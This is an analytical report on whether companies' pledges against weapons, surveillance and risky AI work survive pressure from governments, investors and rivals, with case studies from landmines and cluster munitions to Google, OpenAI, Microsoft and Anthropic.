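Quantic changed its mind in May 2000 and adopted a policy against knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines. By then, according to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*, 19 other companies had renounced involvement in making the mines, but 23 had not, including General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Alliant. Quantic gave up no more business with its promise than the other companies had with their earlier ones, because the army still had no known plans to buy mines.

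The closest thing to a test came after February 2004, when George W. Bush's administration abandoned the goal of joining the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Back in Business?* (2005) reported that the Pentagon then asked for $1.08 billion to produce new landmine systems between 2006 and 2011. One of them, Spider, was a web of tripwires connected to small explosives. An operator would normally decide whether to set them off, but early designs could also let the victim trigger them. Human Rights Watch named Textron and Alliant as joint developers, and Day & Zimmermann and General Dynamics as the main subcontractors.

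None of the four was among the 17 companies originally listed as having renounced mines. Alliant had refused, Day & Zimmermann hadn't replied, and the other two were not among the 47 companies contacted. The Pentagon could therefore get its new system without asking any of the 17 to break its promise. The Pentagon later said an operator would always set off Spider's explosives, which took the system outside the treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine.

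American policy has changed several times since then. Barack Obama banned production of antipersonnel mines in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the ban in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. The military acquired no new antipersonnel mines while the 2020 policy was in force. In December 2025 Hegseth issued a memo (Department of War, 2025) that again allows the department to produce or buy mines if they destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. The memo also removed geographic limits on their use. If the department orders new antipersonnel mines under this policy, that will be a real test of whether companies keep their old pledges.

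It may be hard to say whom those pledges still bind. Hughes and the chip maker Siliconix had both renounced mines, but Raytheon, which had refused to, bought Hughes's defence business in 1997, and Vishay, which had also refused, bought most of Siliconix in 1998. A letter signed by the president of a company that no longer exists only weakly constrains the managers who now run its factories.

The pledges also did not cover anti-tank mines. In September 2025 Northrop Grumman, which had bought Alliant's successor, won an $18.85 million contract for canisters that scatter such mines from vehicles, according to Army Recognition (2025).

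### Why Textron stopped making cluster weapons

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. A 2008 treaty bans these weapons, but the United States has not joined it. On 30 August 2016 the American manufacturer Textron announced that it would stop making its version, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon.

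Textron had already lost most of its market. The US Air Force had been its main customer, but according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, the government last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, and American factories made them only for foreign buyers after that. One buyer was Saudi Arabia, which was using the weapon in Yemen. In May 2016 the US government suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia because of the harm to civilians.

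Textron said it was ending cluster bomb production for commercial reasons. Its spokesman blamed reduced orders and called the weapon "smart" and "reliable", according to AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016). The company also told regulators that every sale needed approval from the administration and Congress, and that the "current political environment" made approval hard to get, as quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production*.

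Campaigners helped to create that environment. American law allowed exports only of cluster munitions that failed less than 1% of the time, and only if the buyer kept them away from civilians. Human Rights Watch documented Textron submunitions that had failed in Yemen, which raised doubts about whether the weapon met the 1% standard, according to the Arms Control Association's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*. In June the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a ban on cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia, by 216 votes to 204. Human Rights Watch (2016) credited the pressure on Textron for its decision, "even if Textron will never admit it".

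The role of investors is less clear. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* says that financial pressure "likely" contributed. The campaign counted 49 financial institutions with about $12.4 billion invested in Textron, figures that the Future of Life Institute reproduced. That total covers only money still invested, so it doesn't show how much other investors had withdrawn or whether Textron found it harder to raise capital. Textron didn't mention investors in its published reasons.

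Textron, which hoped to keep selling weapons, had reason to blame weak demand, and the campaign had reason to claim a victory because it needed supporters. Their accounts are still compatible. The campaign's evidence from Yemen probably helped bring about the suspension, and difficult approvals made an already shrinking business even less attractive. Textron gave up sales that its own government was making hard to win, so its exit is weak evidence about whether companies can resist a powerful customer. It also announced the exit as a business decision and did not promise never to make the weapon again.

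Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* reported that Textron had announced its final deliveries. Textron remained an arms maker and has since developed the US Army's XM204, a munition that soldiers place on the ground and that attacks vehicles from above. Basmaci and Chappell write in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* that no American company now produces cluster munitions.

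### The shell that changed manufacturers

The Pentagon has since found a foreign supplier. On 30 September 2025 it awarded a contract for a new 155mm cluster shell, the XM1208, to Tomer, an arms company owned by the Israeli government. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) puts the deal at $210 million over three years. Basmaci and Chappell report that the Pentagon could spend up to $829.1 million under the contract. Tomer's sales the previous year were $173 million.

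Tomer directly replaced Elbit Systems, a private Israeli contractor, rather than Textron, whose weapon was a bomb dropped from aircraft to destroy vehicles. In 2018 Elbit bought the state-owned firm that had developed the shell, then known as the M999. Investors in countries that had joined the cluster munitions treaty objected, so Elbit cancelled production and pledged not to make any cluster weapons. The Israeli government had set up Tomer in 2018 with no such restriction, and the US Army later adopted the M999 under its new name.

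Investor pressure worked on Elbit because it had private shareholders, but Tomer, a state-owned company, could take over the design without satisfying private investors. The Intercept doesn't show that Israel created Tomer for this purpose, but the result was that the Pentagon could get the shell from Tomer without persuading Elbit to break its promise.

Whether Elbit kept its promise is uncertain. A US Army publication from 2024 lists it as a production partner for the XM1208. The listing could be a mistake or refer to work that Elbit didn't consider part of making a cluster weapon. Elbit hadn't responded to The Intercept's questions when the article appeared, and the Army didn't say whether the company was involved.

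The army says the new shell meets its safety requirements, which call for fewer than 1% of bomblets to fail. The maker of an earlier Israeli cluster weapon, the M85, claimed a hazardous failure rate below 0.1%, but researchers who examined strikes in Lebanon found that about 10% of the bomblets had failed to explode. There is no public data on how the new shell performs in combat.

The purchase also restarted production in Israel. The country had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). In December 2025 the US Army began looking for American companies that could make 30,000 of the shells a year. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reported no evidence of new American production by September 2026, but it did report signs that the United States planned it. An order on that scale would be the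 first serious test of whether American arms makers will stay out of the business when their own government wants them to return.

### Six robot makers and a promise about weapons

On 6 October 2022 six robotics organisations published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, signed with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They promised that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and would not help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk.

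The letter placed few limits on military customers. An army could still buy a robot to inspect a building or carry supplies, and a signatory could still design a special-purpose machine for combat. The companies also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. Their stated concern was individuals who attached makeshift weapons to robots they had bought.

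Boston Dynamics probably gave up little by signing the letter. The US military had paid for much of its early research, but the Marine Corps shelved the company's robotic pack mule in 2015, partly because it was too noisy. The company's terms of sale also prohibited weapons before the letter. When an art group mounted a paintball gun on a Spot in 2021, Boston Dynamics said that violating the terms would void the robot's warranty and end its updates, service and repairs. These penalties give the company some control after a sale, but they might not deter an army that needs a robot for only one mission.

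The Pentagon also had little reason to press Boston Dynamics to change its policy, because a military that wanted an armed robot had another supplier. Ghost Robotics, an American rival that did not sign, had shown a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at a US Army exhibition in October 2021.

Among the other signatories, Agility makes robots for warehouses and ANYbotics makes them for industrial inspection, so armed versions were never an important market for either. Clearpath had military customers and nominally gave up more, but it had already promised in 2014 not to build autonomous weapons. Rockwell Automation, which makes factory equipment, bought it in 2023. Open Robotics had almost no control over how people used its main product, a free set of software tools that anyone may download and use for any purpose, including building weapons.

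Unitree's robots have caused the most trouble for the pledge. In 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a small four-legged robot that observers identified as a Unitree model. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog, which observers again attributed to Unitree, firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. Neither case proves that the company broke the pledge, because its smaller robots cost a few thousand dollars and an army can buy one through a reseller without saying what it is for. The letter's signers promised to review customers' plans only when possible, and they often can't when a robot is sold this way.

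No government is known to have asked any of the six signatories to withdraw the promise, so it counts as untested. Two armies appear to have put weapons on a signatory's robots without needing to ask the company to withdraw its promise.

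## Technology companies' pledges on military and police work from 2018 to 2025

The robot makers signed their letter before any army is known to have asked them for a weapon, whereas Google promised not to build AI for weapons only after its staff found out it was already working for the Pentagon. In late 2017 the company had joined Project Maven, which used machine learning to label buildings and other objects in drone footage to help air force analysts identify targets. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that allowed no press release without mutual consent. The public did not learn of the deal until March 2018.

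### The Maven protest

Diane Greene, Google's cloud chief, told staff that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million. But internal emails quoted in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. A sales manager also called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, which included JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017, so Google could easily afford to give up $15 million. The larger risk was annoying a customer that was about to spend billions.

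Gizmodo (2018) reported in May that nearly 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the contract and about a dozen had resigned. The protest seemed to have achieved little by then, and executives were still defending the project. The Intercept published the emails on 31 May, and the next day Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. Embarrassment over the figures may have contributed to the decision, though the timing doesn't prove it.

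The petition had asked for a policy against all future military work, but the principles Google published a week later were much narrower. They ruled out weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The weapons ban covered only technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Google had described Maven as a tool that flagged images for a person to review, so it could have argued that even Maven complied.

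Google called its AI principles "concrete standards", but it could change them without anyone else's agreement, and on the same page it promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Employees and journalists were watching the company closely in 2018.

Project Maven continued after Google stopped building its image recognition. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Google's senior vice president Kent Walker told staff that another company would take over and run some of the work on Google's basic cloud service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new arrangement. Under the company's principles, they had to consider whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom system, which made basic computing fairly easy to approve.

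In October 2018 Google also declined to bid for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes Google as saying that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of it. The missing certifications make this weaker evidence of sacrifice, because a company that expects to lose a contract can cite its principles while giving up little. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI and shared the replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among four companies. Google became one of them in December 2022, while its ban on AI weapons was still in place.

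### What Google deleted and what it kept

All four bans were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Google removed them on 4 February, two weeks after Trump returned to office. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the change, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security.

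In 2025, Google dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, though these had given outsiders the best chance of telling whether a particular sale broke the rules. It kept the vaguest parts of the 2018 text. The 2018 ban on harmful technology had an exception for work whose benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and Google now applies that balancing test across its AI work. The principles also still refer to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

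A Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance. In a letter two weeks later, Senator Markey's office (2025) complained that the new principles raised "more questions than answers" and asked Google to explain its plans in writing.

No public record shows that the Pentagon asked Google to delete the ban. This report therefore counts the ban as dropped without known customer pressure, although Google may have anticipated what the Pentagon would want.

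### Why the second protest failed

In April 2026 Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google couldn't monitor how the military used its models on isolated networks, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard. The number of signatures later reached about 1,000. Google still signed a deal that let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful government purpose.

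The protest was smaller than the one in 2018. Signatories fell from nearly 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees at the time of Maven to about 0.5% of roughly 190,000 by 2026. These figures may understate the opposition. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind researcher who said that many colleagues had never heard of the deal or the letter, because management hadn't told staff it was negotiating.

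Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told the same reporter why she thought staff had lost influence. She said layoffs and cost-cutting had made tech workers easier to replace, and some companies now hoped that AI could do engineers' jobs. Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder to organise. Nolan is a critic of the company, but both changes would plausibly weaken a protest. In the earlier model, layoffs reduce what a company loses when staff are angry, and losing internal forums makes staff less likely to find out in time.

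Military revenue is a limited explanation, because the classified work was an amendment to a contract worth up to $200 million, less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. Google may have been thinking of later contracts, as it was in 2017. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was seeking billions of dollars for AI systems.

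Rivals had been willing to do this work in 2018 too, when Amazon was among the companies competing for Maven. But the penalty for refusing had changed by 2026. The Pentagon had let Google leave Maven without any known retaliation, but now it had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI and xAI had also accepted similar terms, so Google could tell critics that it was doing nothing unusual.

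None of this can explain the February 2025 deletion, which came a year before Anthropic's designation. Management's attitude seems to have changed first. Google had avoided JEDI, but it joined the successor program in 2022, dropped the weapons ban in 2025 and told staff in 2026 that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist who had tried to stop the deal, has since left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't cave, and that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later maintained that the AI principles "haven't changed".

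A Google director also left in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October over its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google is not known to have changed the contract in response. About a dozen resignations accompanied a reversal in 2018, so the number of people leaving doesn't seem to determine the result. It probably matters more whether management thinks many others will follow.

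### OpenAI removes two words

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among its forbidden uses. The company published a rewritten policy that day without those words, though it still barred customers from using OpenAI's services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission. It cited a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect open-source software from attack.

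OpenAI's old wording would have prohibited an army from using the company's chatbot to draft a training manual, and perhaps to write a payroll program. The new wording permits both and is unclear about work closer to combat. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on systems that detect and counter drones. OpenAI described the work as defensive, a distinction that wouldn't have mattered under a ban on all military uses.

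OpenAI could narrow its pledge without anyone's consent, and it did so without drawing attention to the deleted words. The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI had little military revenue to protect at the time, but a broad ban would have kept it out of a market its rivals were entering. Again, there is no public evidence that a customer demanded the change. OpenAI's staff held no protest like the one over Maven.

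### Facial recognition after George Floyd

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of facial recognition within four days. Civil liberties groups had campaigned against police use of the technology for years, and researchers had found that commercial systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The table also includes Axon, which makes police body cameras and had made a similar promise a year earlier.

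| Company | Wording | What it stood to lose | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | It "no longer offers general purpose" facial recognition | A product that reportedly earned little | Won a British government contract for photo matching in 2023 |
| Amazon | "One-year moratorium on police use" | Cheap cloud services sold to police | Extended until further notice in 2021 |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police "until we have a national law in place" | Possible future sales | Still no such law five years later |
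| Axon | No face matching on body cameras "at this time" | A feature for its main customers | Field trial with Canadian police in 2025 |

Each company could change its promise alone, but the promises differed in what would happen if the company did nothing. Amazon's would have lapsed after a year. Microsoft's was to continue until Congress passed a law "grounded in human rights", a condition that gave Microsoft some room to decide that a weak law didn't count. Amazon extended its promise a month before it was due to end, although Microsoft's had seemed more likely to last.

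Amazon's and Microsoft's pledges not to sell facial recognition to police were probably easy to keep. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the best-known users of Amazon's service, paid about $7 a month for its searches. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, most of them small, so no single local force could threaten Amazon in the way the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Police who wanted facial recognition could also buy it from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had made no such pledge. No police force is known to have put serious pressure on Amazon or Microsoft, so their pledges are largely untested.

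In 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company was leaving the general-purpose facial recognition business and opposed using the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. In 2023, IBM won a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that matches fingerprints and photographs for police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its pledge because the system couldn't process video and was not a tool for mass surveillance. The words "general purpose" support that argument, but many people who read in 2020 that IBM was giving up facial recognition would have been surprised by the contract. The pledge therefore counts as narrowed by interpretation.

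Amazon's detailed terms also narrow the moratorium on "police use" to face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. In January 2024, a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Amazon's image analysis service, Rekognition. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium and pointed out that Rekognition can also recognise objects and text. The inventory didn't show that the FBI was comparing faces, so it isn't evidence of a breach, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a ban on one feature of a product that police may otherwise buy.

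Microsoft's promise covered police departments in the United States, but the company was less clear about federal agencies and foreign police. In 2024 it added a ban on facial recognition by or for US police to the terms for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. This made the promise contractual for one set of products, although Microsoft still controls the terms.

Axon had the most to lose, since police forces are its main customers. In June 2019 it accepted its ethics board's advice that face matching wasn't reliable enough for body cameras, and said it would not commercialise the feature "at this time". The board had no veto. In 2022 Axon went against the board's advice and announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser, and nine board members resigned.

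In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. The software compared faces recorded by about 50 officers with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people. Officers did not get alerts during the test, because specialists reviewed the matches afterwards. Axon called the trial early field research, not a product launch. The trial did not contradict the wording of Axon's pledge, which was only that it would not commercialise the feature for the time being. But testing the technology on members of the public is a step back from keeping it off police cameras. The pledge set no criteria for deciding when the technology, or the rules around it, had become good enough.

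### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli intelligence unit

Cloud companies struggle to enforce pledges about how customers use their services, because they normally promise not to look at the data customers store. Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how far a company can enforce its rules despite this.

In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or used its technology to harm people. The company acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on government clouds run by other companies.

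On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The unit's officers could collect, play back and analyse the contents of millions of calls a day, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited the mass surveillance of civilians, so the company didn't need a new policy to act on the report.

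The investigators used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements and staff messages, and didn't open any of the ministry's files. On 25 September, seven weeks after the newspaper's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this evidence supported elements of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had disabled specified subscriptions.

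Microsoft also had access to business records in May, but in August it had a precise allegation and so knew where to look. Smith thanked The Guardian for finding sources with information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments. Senior managers also had some concern that employees in Israel hadn't been fully open about what they knew. So Microsoft could stop the forbidden use, but it depended on outsiders to discover it.

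Microsoft kept its commitment in a limited way. It continued to sell other software and cloud services to the defence ministry and to help protect Israel from cyberattacks. Intelligence sources said Israel planned to move the surveillance data to Amazon, in which case Microsoft's withdrawal would not have ended the surveillance. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* in June 2026, Microsoft confirmed the original findings and promised a new channel for employees to report concerns and stricter reviews before national security contracts. By then the head of its Israeli business was leaving.

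Enforcement may have affected people who had nothing to do with the surveillance. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026) reports that Microsoft's restrictions are complicating the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. A supplier that cuts off a government can't always predict what else the government used the service for.

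### What Google and Amazon had reportedly signed away

Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its security services and military, in 2021. The contract runs for an initial seven years. An investigation that The Wire republished describes leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, which include a finalised version of the contract.

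According to the documents, neither company may suspend or restrict Israel's use of its services, even if that use breaks the company's terms or the company later changes its policies. A company that did either would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The government may "make use of any service" as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms resemble the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon later demanded in 2026, but they also include penalties for the supplier.

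Israeli officials wrote these terms partly because they expected employees, shareholders or foreign courts to press the companies to leave. The contract used Schelling's method against the companies' own promises by making those promises expensive to honour. The companies would have to weigh any anger they might later face from staff against a contractual penalty they had accepted from the start.

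| | Microsoft | Google and Amazon, according to the leaked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians | The contract overrides the companies' terms of service |
| Who could change it | Microsoft, which writes the standard terms | Neither company without Israel's agreement |
| Who was watching | Reporters, employees and shareholders | Much the same groups, but the terms were secret until leaks |
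| What was at stake | Part of its business with the ministry, of undisclosed value | Shares of a $1.2 billion contract, plus penalties |
| Response to a breach | It could disable the service, and did | Disabling the service would itself breach the contract |

Google's 2018 principles, which included a ban on surveillance that violated international norms, were still on its website when it signed the contract. The ban stayed there for almost four more years, though if the leaked terms are accurate, Google had no contractual way to enforce it against this customer. Managers knew roughly what they were giving up, because a Google lawyer had warned before the award that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government".

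Google disputes this account. It says its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and that nothing has changed. It declined to say which Israeli demands it had accepted. Amazon said it couldn't see what customers ran on its systems and wouldn't discuss customers without their consent. The finance ministry refused to disclose the commercial terms but said both companies had "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's interests. None of the three directly denied the ban on suspending service, and their replies were less specific than the leaked text.

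Microsoft's situation was similar to Google's and Amazon's, but not identical. Reporters gave Microsoft a detailed account of one unit's misuse of one service, and no public finding about Nimbus has been as specific. Microsoft also had to consider data held in the Netherlands, and European law may have added to the pressure. Google and Amazon might have done nothing even if they had been free to act. The contracts determined which responses were available. Microsoft could act within weeks, while Google and Amazon would first have had to decide whether to break a contract with a government.

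Microsoft was free to enforce its standard terms in 2025 partly because it had lost the competition for Nimbus, a contract that would have replaced them. The winners' willingness to accept Israel's conditions was reportedly one reason they beat Microsoft. Microsoft later accepted "any lawful use" terms from the Pentagon, a far larger customer, so its 2025 decision is weak evidence that it would insist on its rules with every customer.

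## Pledges under pressure from investors

Microsoft could cut off one Israeli intelligence unit and risk only part of one customer's business. A company that needs outside capital risks much more by refusing its investors, because their money may pay for everything else it does. AI developers are particularly vulnerable to investor pressure because they must commit huge sums to computing before they know how much their next models will earn.

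Investors have the most power just before they invest, when they can attach conditions to the money and ask for a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, its shareholders can vote on directors and proposals, or sell their shares. A falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid partly in shares. Managers who are only considering a public offering may also drop promises they expect to put investors off.

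Investors can use the same powers to defend a promise. The Norwegian government's stake in Dyno Nobel helped make that company's landmine pledge stricter, and Elbit's shareholders pushed it out of cluster weapons.

### OpenAI's limit on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a company in 2019 to raise billions of dollars. OpenAI (2019) promised that the first investors would receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything above investors' and employees' caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. The nonprofit's board would control the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements stating that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

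These were contract terms as well as public promises, but OpenAI left itself room to change them by writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The cap was already loosening by 2023. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites reports that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that compounds, an investor who put in $10 million under the original cap could receive up to $1 billion at first and up to about $6.2 billion after ten annual rises. A cap growing that fast would eventually stop limiting anyone whose investment grew more slowly.

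The first serious test of the nonprofit's control over OpenAI came in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it depended on people and money it didn't control. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

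Investors then made restructuring a condition of funding. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors reclaim their money if it did not become a more conventional company within two years. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would hold shares but give up control. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

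The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could challenge that plan in court. State law requires them to ensure that charities use their assets for their stated purpose. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company completed the reorganisation on 28 October.

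| Subject | 2019 terms | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first investors | No cap |
| The nonprofit's share | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the company, and more if the share price rises over tenfold in 15 years |
| Control | The nonprofit's board controls the company | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
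| Directors' duties | The charter comes before investors' stakes | Directors balance the mission with shareholders' interests, but consider only the mission on safety and security |

The attorneys general made the last exception one of their conditions. They also required OpenAI to notify them before major changes and to keep a safety committee at the nonprofit with the power to stop a release.

The reorganisation improved the nonprofit's position if OpenAI does moderately well and worsened it if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the case the cap was meant for. Suppose all the old caps added up to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received nothing from the first $1 trillion of payouts and everything after that, whereas its new 26% stake gives it a share from the first dollar. The two arrangements are worth the same when payouts total about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit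 would have received $4 trillion under the old terms and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones, before any extra shares.

OpenAI dropped the cap under investor pressure but only narrowed the promise of nonprofit control. The nonprofit still chooses the directors, who must now weigh shareholders' interests in most decisions. SoftBank completed its investment that December, so it evidently accepted this weaker form of control. The difference also fits Schelling's point about who can release someone from a commitment. OpenAI and its investors had strong reasons to agree to remove the cap, and the public, which stood to gain from it, took no part in the negotiations. But the nonprofit could not give up control without satisfying two public officials with legal powers.

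### Anthropic's promise to pause

No such official backed Anthropic's pause promise. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The policy set out safety levels for increasingly dangerous models, with security and deployment rules for each. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in the company.

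Anthropic's promise already had escape clauses. The first version allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The October 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its unilateral promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate with a much weaker one. It would delay development only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, so it would not have to stop if another company was ahead. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

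Kaplan's main reason was that Anthropic couldn't bind itself while its rivals pressed ahead. The company added that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be beyond any single company. The argument is a fair one. If only careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace. A company that can't meet its own standard may also be tempted to claim that it has met it.

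Critics were not persuaded. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft and took the change as a sign that safety methods were falling behind the technology. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the policy to a mast from which Anthropic untied itself. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, and the 2024 escape clause had already addressed it. To use that clause, Anthropic would have had to point to a particular danger from another developer, whereas rewriting the policy required only a general argument about racing.

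### Investors, customers or rivals?

The public evidence most clearly suggests that the pressure came from rivals. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, and no investor or customer is known to have asked for it. Anthropic published the new policy on the day Hegseth met Amodei, which raises the suspicion of Pentagon pressure, but the Pentagon's complaint was about limits on use. A military that wanted better models had little to gain from the removal of a clause about training, except that it made a pause less likely.

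Investors may still have influenced the change without asking for it. Twelve days earlier, Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round that valued it at $380 billion, about 95 times its value when it made the promise. Few people would pay that price for a company they expected to stop developing new models. Competition also hurts a company mainly because its customers and investors can move to a rival. But Anthropic raised the money while the old policy was still in force, so there is no sign that investors made its removal a condition.

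That same week, the managers who dropped Anthropic's promise to pause refused the Pentagon's demand and kept two limits on military use. Cost partly explains the difference. When Anthropic first resisted, it was risking a contract worth at most $200 million, whereas a long pause could threaten the whole company. But Anthropic still refused after Hegseth threatened a designation that could cost it billions, which weakens that explanation.

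The two promises also had different purposes. Anthropic can keep its own model out of autonomous weapons even if the Pentagon buys a substitute, much as a drug maker can keep its medicine out of executions. A pause is meant to reduce the danger from AI in general, and it may achieve little if everyone else continues. A company can therefore tell itself that abandoning a pause does no harm, which is harder when it is asked to supply its own model for a use it has forbidden. The promise on uses also left little to interpret because it named two of them, while the pause depended on Anthropic's judgement of whether its safeguards were good enough.

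### What Anthropic told future shareholders

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share registration on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and published the document in October. Until then, investors could only guess how much control they would have. The research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 but said the score could end up anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

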